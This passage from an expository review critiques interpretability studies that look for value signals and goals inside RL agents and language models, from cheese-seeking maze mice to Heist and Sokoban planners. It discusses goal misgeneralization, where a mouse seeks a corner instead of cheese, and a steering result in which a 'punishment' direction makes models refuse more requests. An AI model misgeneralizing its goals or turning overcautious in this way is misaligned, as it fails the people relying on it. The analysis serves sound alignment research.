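| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random coordinates | 74.6% |
| Coordinates picked by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Coordinates with the largest weights in part of the layer | 71.6% |
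| Coordinates picked by Wanda, a method for finding the weights a network needs most | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 5 lowered accuracy to 1.2%. Removing those in layer 2 also lowered accuracy by 40 points on a second set of mathematics problems and by 16 points on science questions. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points in either direction.

The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but it is less clear that this is because they carry a value estimate. A model shouldn't need an estimate of success to add two numbers. Losing the estimate might do some harm if the model used it to decide when to check its work or try another method, but a fall to 1.2% suggests that the edit destroyed something more basic. The contrast with factual recall could also arise because solving a mathematics problem takes many more steps than naming a fact, so small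 errors have more chances to accumulate.

Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary, not as conclusive causal evidence. They acknowledge that the selection might change if they trained the probe on different answers, and that it might overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they write that the experiments "confirm" a specific tie to reward.

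### What else could the signal be?

*Confidence.* This experiment can't separate value from confidence, because if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward equals the probability of being right. Xu and colleagues even recommend using value neurons to predict a model's confidence. Leathers and Olson separated value from salience by adding penalties. An experimenter could similarly separate value from confidence by telling the model that some questions are worth ten points and others one, or that a wrong answer will earn the reward. A value signal should then follow the points, and a confidence signal the probability of being right.

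Before the model begins to answer, everything the probe can detect comes from the question and the model's processing of it. A simple clue to difficulty, such as the question's length, might therefore account for much of what the probe predicts. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67, against 0.62 for question length. Length did better for the smallest model on both benchmarks, by 0.77 to 0.71 on the mathematics problems. The comparison also slightly favoured value neurons, because the researchers used whichever degree of pruning gave the best score.

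The dopamine neurons are a better test of whether the model has more than an estimate of difficulty, because they concern changes within a single answer. Xu and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each paragraph by having the model finish the answer several times from that point. They trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph had raised or lowered that chance. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the estimated changes was weak, averaging 0.28 across layers even when they kept only large changes. Using the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step still raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

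Some coordinates of the residual stream are consistently far larger than the rest, and removing them can disrupt a network regardless of what they represent. Many models, including the Qwen models, divide the vector by its overall size before each layer's computations. Suppose one coordinate is 100 and 99 others are 1. The division shrinks each of the others to about 0.1. If an experimenter sets the large coordinate to zero, the others stay at about 1 after the division, so the next computation receives them at ten times their usual size.

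Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2. Removing coordinates known for massive activations left accuracy on MATH500 almost unchanged, and removing another group of unusual coordinates lowered it by 9 points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38. So activation size is probably not the whole explanation in that layer. They reported no such test for layer 5, where the damage was greatest.

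In a related result, the researchers independently selected the top 1% of coordinates in the model before and after reinforcement learning. The two selections shared about 44% of their members, compared with the 1% expected by chance. This could mean that the original model already had a value estimate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because unusually large coordinates might also stay in the same places through further training.

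The statistical error caused by drift in the striatum studies does not affect the value neurons' AUC, because each question contributes only one reading, taken before the answer begins. It could affect the plots of individual dopamine neurons over the course of an answer. The main example, coordinate 1517 in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. With thousands of coordinates, some will do this by chance in a given answer. Comparing each coordinate with the prediction errors from other answers, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did with other sessions, would show how often this happens.

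*Preference.* Xu and colleagues motivate their search with the formula that links values to choice probabilities in an ideal, partly random agent. They suggest that a capable model may therefore contain information about value. But the same choice probabilities are compatible with any V, so a network could choose well without representing V. The simulated animal that learned only a preference is an example.

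Two other experiments provide better evidence that language models use signals of this kind. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They found sparse autoencoder features that matched TD errors, and changing those features disrupted the model's estimates of value.

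*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) trained several language models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. The researchers compared the activations before rewarded and punished moves to obtain a vector for each. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and abandon lines of reasoning too often, even on tasks unrelated to the maze. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Steering had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so the training had used a direction that already existed. The direction also distinguished right answers from wrong ones among answers given with similar confidence, so it probably represents more than confidence.

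This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy after ablation, because the models behaved as if things were going badly. It is still uncertain how closely the direction matches a value estimate in the technical sense, since the effects largely persisted when the models learned from example moves through ordinary training instead of reinforcement learning.

### Finding out what a value estimate is about

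A value estimate measures how well things are going for an agent, but it doesn't identify the agent's goal. Suppose one mouse wants cheese and another wants the top-right corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the mice could both have a value estimate of 0.9 when they are one step away. Even a probe that recovered this number perfectly would not tell them apart. An experimenter would have to move the cheese and see which mouse's estimates changed.

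When the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emojis in the maze, the resulting vectors had the same effects. Someone reading the position along the direction of these vectors could tell that a model was doing well, but not which emoji it had learned to reach. Steering along that direction made models act as if things were going well or badly, but didn't give them a new emoji to reach.

Some value signals are tied to a particular object. In a monkey's brain, an offer value cell responds to the value of one juice, and a chosen juice cell indicates which juice the monkey will take, so the chosen juice cell is closer to representing a target. Xu and colleagues' experiment could not identify a comparable object for their value neurons. The researchers counted correct answers as reward and trained the probe to predict them, so they would have found a signal for correctness whether or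 not the model was aiming for correct answers.

Even when an experimenter knows what an agent's value estimate responds to, the agent may be pursuing something else, as happened with the critic and the actor in CoinRun.

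## A maze agent whose target can be moved by editing one activation

Mini and colleagues searched the simulated mouse's neural network for its target, and later searches for goals inside trained agents build on their study. They found channels that track where the cheese is, and they could often redirect the mouse by changing one activation. They conclude that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". That conclusion depends on whether a signal for the cheese's location counts as a goal.

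### Cheese or corner

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed the maze in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of it. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 mice, placing the cheese for the *n*th mouse somewhere in the *n*-by-*n* block of squares in the top-right corner. Mice trained with larger blocks were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a guide unless the block was quite large.

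Mini and colleagues mainly studied mouse number 5. In training, the cheese could be on any open square of a 5-by-5 block in the top-right corner of the maze, so running to the corner was not enough. When the researchers put the cheese outside that block, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes ran to the top-right corner, and in a few mazes did neither. The network sees the whole maze at every step but has no memory, so it has to compute where to go again at each step.

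To see whether the mouse's choices followed a pattern, the researchers ran it in 10,000 random mazes. The mazes have no loops, so each has only one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner. The researchers kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the 5-by-5 block and the two routes split at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors.

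The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line, or far from the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line. The distance from the corner mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%. Mini and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and another where it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

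The researchers were especially interested in the straight-line distance to the cheese. An agent that only sought to reach its reward quickly would respond to the number of steps to the cheese and ignore its distance through walls. They infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence is thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. When they repeated the analysis on 12 of the other mice, with far fewer mazes for each, the distance had no weight in three cases and the opposite effect in one.

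The agent seems to be heading for the corner, not just moving up and right out of habit. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested one of these maze agents in a maze with no cheese, and it moved up with a probability of more than 80%. But in a maze where the route to the corner began with a step left, it moved left with a probability of 96%. Each result comes from a single maze, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

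Mini and colleagues describe the mouse as having several goals and pursuing one or another depending on the situation. A mouse with a single objective that traded closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner would make the same choices, so statistics on behaviour cannot show which description is right.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and looked at each of the 128 channels halfway through the network. In 11 of them, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. They picked these channels by eye, so they still had to test whether the mouse used them and, if so, whether it used them to locate the cheese.

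The researchers copied the 11 channels from a run on a second maze into a run on the first, a technique called activation patching. If the channels affect the mouse's choice only by encoding where the cheese is, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change that choice, however different the walls are. Copying them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should change it. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place.

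The gap is good evidence that the mouse uses the channels' information about the cheese. The 40% is harder to interpret. The other 117 channels still came from the original maze, so if any of them also encode the cheese's location, the later layers received two conflicting locations. In some mazes, the mouse would have headed for the corner anyway. A natural comparison would be how often the mouse's choice changes when someone moves the real cheese.

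The 11% shows that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. A second test, in which the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, supports the same conclusion.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

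Only the cheese channels had a clearly larger effect when the cheese's location changed, as expected, but about 70% of their effect remained when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse's actions. They also note that an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares, since most squares offer no real choice.

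Training with only one prize may be why the agent has channels set aside for one object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that a related agent, which collects several keys, uses the same channels for all of them.

### Moving the target by hand

If the later layers get the cheese's location from these channels, writing a different location into them should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues chose a square, found the matching cell in channel 55 and set that one activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5 at every step. The mouse often found its way around the walls to the area they had chosen and ignored the real cheese, but in other mazes it didn't go to the chosen area.

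The edited value is much larger than the network normally produces, since channel 55 usually reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese. The researchers tuned the value by hand on one maze. When they edited the square in all 11 channels at once, +1.0 in each was enough.

To measure the effect across whole mazes, they used the *normalised path probability*. For a square *t* steps from the start, it is

P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t),

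where s₀, s₁ and so on are the squares along the direct route and π(a|s) is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at each. Taking the *t*-th root makes near and distant squares comparable. If the mouse makes every right move with a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the route is 5 steps or 50. An agent that chose evenly among the mouse's five actions (four moves and staying put) would score 0.2.

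In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. They had removed the cheese to make the results less noisy, so the mark had to overcome only the agent's tendency to go to the corner.

These scores do not measure how often the mouse reached its target. Suppose a route has 20 steps, and the mouse makes each of 19 moves correctly with a probability of 0.95 but takes the correct turn at one fork only 5% of the time. Its score is 0.82, but it has only a 2% chance of completing the route without a mistake. Most moves in a maze are along corridors, where the mouse would often do the same thing whether it was heading for the corner or the mark. It can therefore have a high average score and still fail at the few squares where the target makes a difference.

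The scores for individual squares are more informative because they show where the edit worked. When the edit changed seven channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top-right corner. It fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route, which is not far above the score for random moves. The edit raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited mouse, but it could reliably set a destination only near a route the mouse already favoured.

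Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese, which they did not find. The network is a single sequence of layers, so all information about the cheese reaches the later layers through these 128 channels, and any that the 11 edited channels lack must be in the other 117. But the edits may also have imitated cheese poorly, since real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel and a single large number may not have the same effect.

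### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also tried to make the mouse lose interest in the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese in it and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and took the difference:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent, so general damage does not explain the effect.

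At the starting square the result is trivial, because subtracting the difference leaves exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to produce the activations for a maze without cheese. The edited mouse still often behaved just like an unedited mouse in a maze without cheese, though in a few mazes it did not.

The vector seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular spot rather than an appetite for cheese. If it represented an appetite, adding it should make the mouse keener, and a vector from one maze should work in any other. But adding the vector had no effect on the mouse's choices, perhaps because the network had already registered the cheese. And a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, although the walls could be quite different.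 Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector probably removes the mouse's ability to see cheese at that location.

### Did the edit change the goal or the perception?

The same doubt applies to the edits to channel 55. When Mini and colleagues first described these edits in an article, a commenter asked why they saw the channel as part of the mouse's motivation, since it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting its motivation to seek cheese. The researcher argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not motivations, so the channel can be one of those parts even if it only encodes a location.

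That is fair, but very different agents could also track the cheese's location. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would need to know where it is, and might have the same 11 channels. Marking a square in channel 55 would then drive this mouse away from the square. Whether a mouse seeks or avoids cheese would depend on how its later layers respond to the mark, which none of these edits changes.

The results fit the perceptual reading well. When the researchers copied the channels from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually headed for the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese that is far from there. An edit that directly set the mouse's destination should have overridden its tendency to go to the top right. The mouse's choices suggest that the edit only changed where the later layers detect cheese, so that tendency still competed with the cheese as usual.

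Another of the researchers supported the motivational reading by pointing out that the channels are not interchangeable. Channels 42 and 88 both respond to the cheese, but each seems to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. This suggests that the later layers contain several cheese-seeking mechanisms, each with its own input, though those inputs may still encode only a location.

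The channels are probably not general-purpose vision either. *High-level interpretability*, a set of exploratory experiments from September 2023, trained probes on an agent that sought cheese, an agent that sought the corner and an untrained network. In the middle and later layers, the cheese's location was easiest to decode from the agent that sought it. An irrelevant red gem was no easier to decode from that agent's activations than from the untrained network's, although the gem was also harder to detect in the original picture. So training seems to preserve the locations of things that matter to the agent's choices. But the mouse that avoids cheese would also pass this test, and *High-level interpretability* acknowledges that its methods cannot yet distinguish an objective from other information an agent uses to choose actions.

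The edits therefore moved the mouse's target in many mazes without changing its standing objective. This can be enough to control a simple agent that reliably approaches cheese. The commenter doubted it would be enough for a more capable agent with complicated plans, because nobody could reliably predict what such an agent would do with a false belief. The researcher agreed, and said the main appeal of the work was understanding how training produces motivations.

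### The pull of the corner

None of the 11 channels explains the mouse's other tendency, which is to head for the top-right corner. The channels were found by moving the cheese and looking for activations that moved with it, and that method is not suited to finding a preference for a corner that mostly stays in the same place. A fixed preference might also need no activation that marks a place, because it could lie in the parameters of the later layers.

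Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, then computed a vector by subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They suggest that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is. But the vector could equally represent an open path in that part of the picture, as the cheese vector seems to represent cheese at a spot.

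A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for the pull in the last layer of channels in the same network. High activity in channel 121 of that layer makes the mouse go up. When the cheese was in its training area, high activity at a decision square almost always meant that the cheese lay along the upward path. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the cases with high activity, but the cheese lay that way in only 39%. When it did not, the upward path led to the corner.

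Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate at finding cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach that corner, so suppressing upward moves would help whatever their cause. The channel appears to signal the direction of travel and not the reason for it, so the choice between the top-right corner and the cheese must be made at least partly in earlier layers. The follow-up offers a "wild guess" about why the network has both tendencies: the mouse first learned to run to the top-right corner, then learned to look for cheese, and training stopped before the old habit had disappeared.

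## An agent that pursues several targets in turn

The simulated mouse had only one prize to look for, so its network never had to track which of several targets came next. In 2026 a master's student at the University of Cape Town posted a study of an agent with several targets. The agent plays Heist, a game from the same collection as the mouse's maze, in which the player steals a gem from behind coloured locks. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the player can open a lock only after collecting the key of that colour. With all three locks in place, the agent had to collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, and then the gem.

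The agent's network follows a design that *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used for a CoinRun agent. It has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the mouse's network, and their activations form map-like channels. Three fully connected layers follow. Each of their units takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and their activations no longer line up with the picture. The agent has no memory. It mastered the game after training for about 800 million steps in freshly generated mazes.

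Only the gem earns points in Heist (*EnvGen*, 2024), so keys are useful only for opening locks. Yet in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of the four arms, the trained agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time, even though it could have walked straight to the gem.

Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns a reward. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. In both games, going for keys would have worked well throughout training. The Heist agent may simply head for the first item in the list blue, green, red, gem that is still in the maze.

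### Reading the current target

The author trained linear probes on most of the layers to predict which object was the agent's current target and which way it would move. Guessing would be right about 20–25% of the time.

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
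| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The author concludes that the network identifies the target in the convolutional layers and then turns it into a direction. The results fit the first claim better than the second. Direction was most decodable in the second fully connected layer, but only by 3.7 points over layer 3a, and decodability dipped between the two.

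The scores in the top and bottom rows are odd. The last layer produces the probabilities of the moves, so a probe there should easily predict the agent's next move. It scored at chance, which suggests that something went wrong with the probe or that its labels did not match the agent's actual moves. In layer 1a, single channels did much better than the probe on the whole layer. Five of them detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five detected red keys and three detected the gem. All the information about the maze in later layers has to pass through layer 1a, so the probe's 20% score there means that it failed to extract information the layer contains.

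Even a probe accuracy of 99.3% is weaker evidence of a target than it seems, because the next key can be inferred from the image. In ordinary levels, if there is a blue key in the maze, the blue key is next. The top right corner of the screen also shows the keys the player already holds. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which keys are left, whether or not the network has chosen one of them. In the cross maze, however, the agent passed over the blue key in 7% of trials. A probe that predicted those exceptions would be much better evidence that the network represents its own choice.

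### One set of channels for every object

Mini and colleagues had found channels that followed the cheese, so one might expect the Heist agent to have some channels for blue keys and others for green. To look for them, the author used a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At every step of the agent's walk, the network processed four versions of the picture that differed only in the object (the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem). The author then averaged each channel over the whole map.

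In layers 3a and 4a, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. A channel's average might rise and fall over the walk in the same way for two objects, but stay lower throughout for one of them. The correlation between these curves averaged 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a. These correlations are high partly because the four pictures share the maze and the agent's position and differ in only a few pixels. The steady gap between the curves is more informative, because it shows that a channel's level depends on which object is present.

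So later layers have shared channels instead of the specialised detectors in layer 1a. A shared channel is harder to interpret than one of the mouse's cheese channels because its level must be compared with a reference level. A higher average could mean either a different object or the same object later in the game.

### What the sparse autoencoders missed

If the channels are shared because of superposition, an SAE should recover a separate feature for each object. The author trained five SAEs on each of layers 3a and 4a, with 128 features for 32 channels (a 4x expansion factor). When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the real activations, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for layer 4a and 102% for layer 3a.

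No feature represented a single key. The author set individual features to chosen values at a single spot in a forked maze and recorded which object the agent went for. Much like the original channels, the same feature could send the agent to different objects depending on its value. Most of the successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they are better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of how the agent ordinarily picks a target.

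The author takes the result as confirmation that the network really does share its channels, and not just because many concepts are squeezed into few units. But an SAE might fail to separate the keys for other reasons. Suppose a network represents the target as an amount along one direction d, with activations of 1·d for blue, 2·d for green and 3·d for red. An SAE can reconstruct all three with one feature whose strength is 1, 2 or 3, and splitting that feature into three has no benefit. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it most would see only red keys and might well label it "red key". These SAEs also processed each position on the map separately, so no single feature could capture a pattern spread over the maze.

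If its sparsity penalty is too weak, an SAE could also reconstruct its input by mostly copying the original channels, and it would then behave like them.

The network may also have no separate representation of its target for a dictionary to find. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to form for aspects of the environment that vary enough in training, though they call the idea highly unproven. When they trained CoinRun agents on only 100 levels, most features became hard to interpret. The Heist mazes varied endlessly in layout, but the order of the keys never changed, so the network had little need to represent its target separately from its progress through the game.

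In the same layers where the SAEs yielded no feature for any key, a linear probe could identify the current target almost every time. Failing to find a "blue key" feature in a dictionary would therefore not have shown that the agent had no such target. The probe had the advantage of labels, which the author could supply because the game has only four possible targets. Plotting each channel's average activation over the course of a game, a much simpler method than either, led to the proposed mechanism.

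### Changing the target with one number

If the channels encode an object's identity by how active they are, shifting all their activations might change which object the agent pursues. The author tried this in the cross maze by adding the same constant to every activation in a layer. These were the best results for each target in the layers the author reported.

| Layer edited | Constant added | Object collected first |
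| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Blue key, 93% |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| 4a | Best for the gem | Gem, 3% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |
| 1a | Best for the gem | Gem, 50% |

The agent still found its way through the maze in most trials, although at the extremes it more often collected nothing. According to the author, the constant worked far better than other methods, including adding or subtracting a vector for an object, as Mini and colleagues had done with cheese. The figures are the best results from a sweep over many constants, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works, and the author could not easily predict which constant would lead to which object.

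To redirect the mouse, an experimenter had to write a location into the network. This edit uses the same constant everywhere on the map, and the author shuffled the objects among the arms from trial to trial, so the edit contains no information about where the green key is. The network found the key from the picture, and the edit changed which key it pursued. That is closer to changing the choice of target than anything in the mouse study, but it works only for objects the agent already pursued in training and does not send the agent to an arbitrary square.

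The edit may still act on the agent's representation of the game's state. As the agent collects keys, the average activation in many channels rises, so adding a positive constant makes an early stage of the game resemble a later one. If the agent registers the blue key as already collected, it would go for the green one, following its usual rule. If so, the edit changes the agent's current target without changing its overall objective.

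The account fits green at +4.8 in layer 4a. It also roughly fits layer 2a, where red peaks at a smaller constant than the gem. But it does not explain why subtracting 5.8 in layer 4a leads to the red key, which comes late in the order. The author tentatively suggests that very low values might "wrap around" and produce an unexpected target.

### Clearing parts of the map

The author looked at where the changes occurred in each channel and saw strongly negative regions along the corridors the agent had yet to visit. When the agent collected an object, activation in the region around it jumped to near zero. In one channel of layer 4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. The author calls this *spatial gating*: negative activations mark the places that still matter, and the network clears each mark once the agent has finished there.

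To test this, the author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze. The walls were unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in every trial. It still avoided those three arms when the author shuffled the objects. By removing channels from the edit one at a time, the author found that 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough for it to work every time. Leaving out one of those 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

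The author also describes the negative activations as suppressing future targets until their turn comes. The two descriptions make opposite predictions. If negative values suppress a target, setting them to zero should make the agent go to it. The agent stayed away, which supports the idea that negative values mark places worth visiting. But marking every place that has something left to collect doesn't explain why the agent goes to the blue key first. The order must depend on something else, perhaps differences in the strength of the marks.

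It is also unclear how later layers would use a negative mark. In the design by Hilton and colleagues, a ReLU follows each convolutional layer and replaces negative numbers with zero. If the Heist agent applies a ReLU directly to these activations, the next layer receives zero for both −12.6 and −0.8, so setting a negative region to zero has no effect. In that case, the edit must have worked by removing positive activations in the same places. The gating account is more plausible if the network pools the activations before the ReLU, because this design's pooling squares the values first, which would turn strongly negative values into large positive ones.

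Either way, clearing a region may just blind the agent to what is there, as subtracting the cheese vector probably did to the mouse. Hilton and colleagues deliberately blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws by changing its weights so that one layer's buzzsaw signal no longer reached the next layer. The share of levels it failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. Similarly, a Heist agent that cannot see anything in three arms of a maze would go to the fourth without any change in its goal. Replacing each region's activations with those from the same maze with that arm empty would help show whether the edit does more than hide the object.

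The author considers the clearing experiment the best causal evidence in the study, because these activations normally take the value zero at times, whereas the large constants push the network into states it never reaches by itself. Setting a whole region to zero in many channels at once could still be unusual. The author accepts that inserting the constants may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it uses to select its own targets. To imitate normal selection more closely, one could copy activations recorded when the green key is next into the network when the blue key is next in the same maze.

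These results come from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The gating pattern also appeared in other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed between them, so anyone steering the agent after further training might have to search for the right channels again.

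## A Sokoban agent whose plan can be read and rewritten

Sokoban is a better place to look for a plan than the mazes or Heist, because many mistakes in it are permanent. The player walks around an 8-by-8 board and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. It can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one, so a box in a corner stays there. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

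Researchers have looked for plans in agents with a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers, each with 32 channels that line up with the board. Unlike the mouse's network, it has a memory, because its activations carry over from one move to the next. Before each move it runs through all three layers three times, with each run called a "tick". The agent has no built-in simulator of the game or search program, yet it behaves as though it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their agent solved an extra 4.7% of levels when they made it stand still for six steps at the start.

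### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it would store its plan as a map, so they gave every square of the board two labels. One records the side from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". If a box will move two squares right and then one up, the squares it leaves have the push labels "right", "right" and "up". The researchers could fill in the labels only after a game had ended, because the labels depend on what the agent did later.

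For each square, a linear probe read the 32 activations at that position and picked one of the five labels. It had only 160 weights, 32 for each label, so it had little capacity to learn the task on its own. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always choosing that label. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label.

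In the second layer, a probe that read the network's activations at one square had an F1 score between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four push directions. A probe on the raw observation of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, but this is a very weak baseline because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about a route. Probes that read a 3-by-3 patch scored about 0.93 on the activations and 0.41 on the observation. A linear probe cannot compute a route around walls, so the network must have already done most of that computation. The agent's own movements were harder to predict, and the one-square probe scored about 0.82 on them in the second layer.

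Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only a little better than probes on the raw observation. So the plan seems to be a map of arrows that shows where each box will go but not which box the agent will push first.

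### Watching the plan form

When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the network ran for 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 games, the decoded map predicted the agent's later behaviour better as these ticks passed. The researchers also built levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed to wait three steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the plan had to extend backward from the far end before it could affect the first push.

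In the examples Bush and colleagues show, arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet. When the researchers put a new wall across a planned route, the agent planned another. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route. These are selected cases in hand-made levels, so they are useful as illustrations of the process but weaker as proof of it.

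The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 sometimes waited by walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Making it stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of these early circles. An observer who inferred its goal from behaviour alone might have concluded that walking in circles was part of that goal.

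### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the map by writing new arrows into it. They marked a square with a label by adding the probe's vector of weights for that label to the activations at that square.

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short way. The researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short way and an arrow on the first square of the long way. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

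| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five sets of random vectors. They are so large that in the third layer at least one random set must have redirected the agent's path in well over half of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short path can make the agent avoid it. The edits also worked less well when the researchers marked only the long route and left the short one unedited, and the drop was larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. The results for box routes in the third layer are the most convincing, because random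 vectors almost never worked there. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since each set of 200 levels consists of 25 designs in eight orientations.

The researchers marked only the first square of the longer route, so the agent had to find the rest. In their examples, the map decoded after the edit showed the entire longer route. The edit therefore changed the agent's plan without damaging its ability to find a route.

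Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent always failed unless it had time to wait. Writing in a single arrow to direct the agent into the corridor, or the box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. In the second layer, however, an arrow for the box did no better than a random vector.

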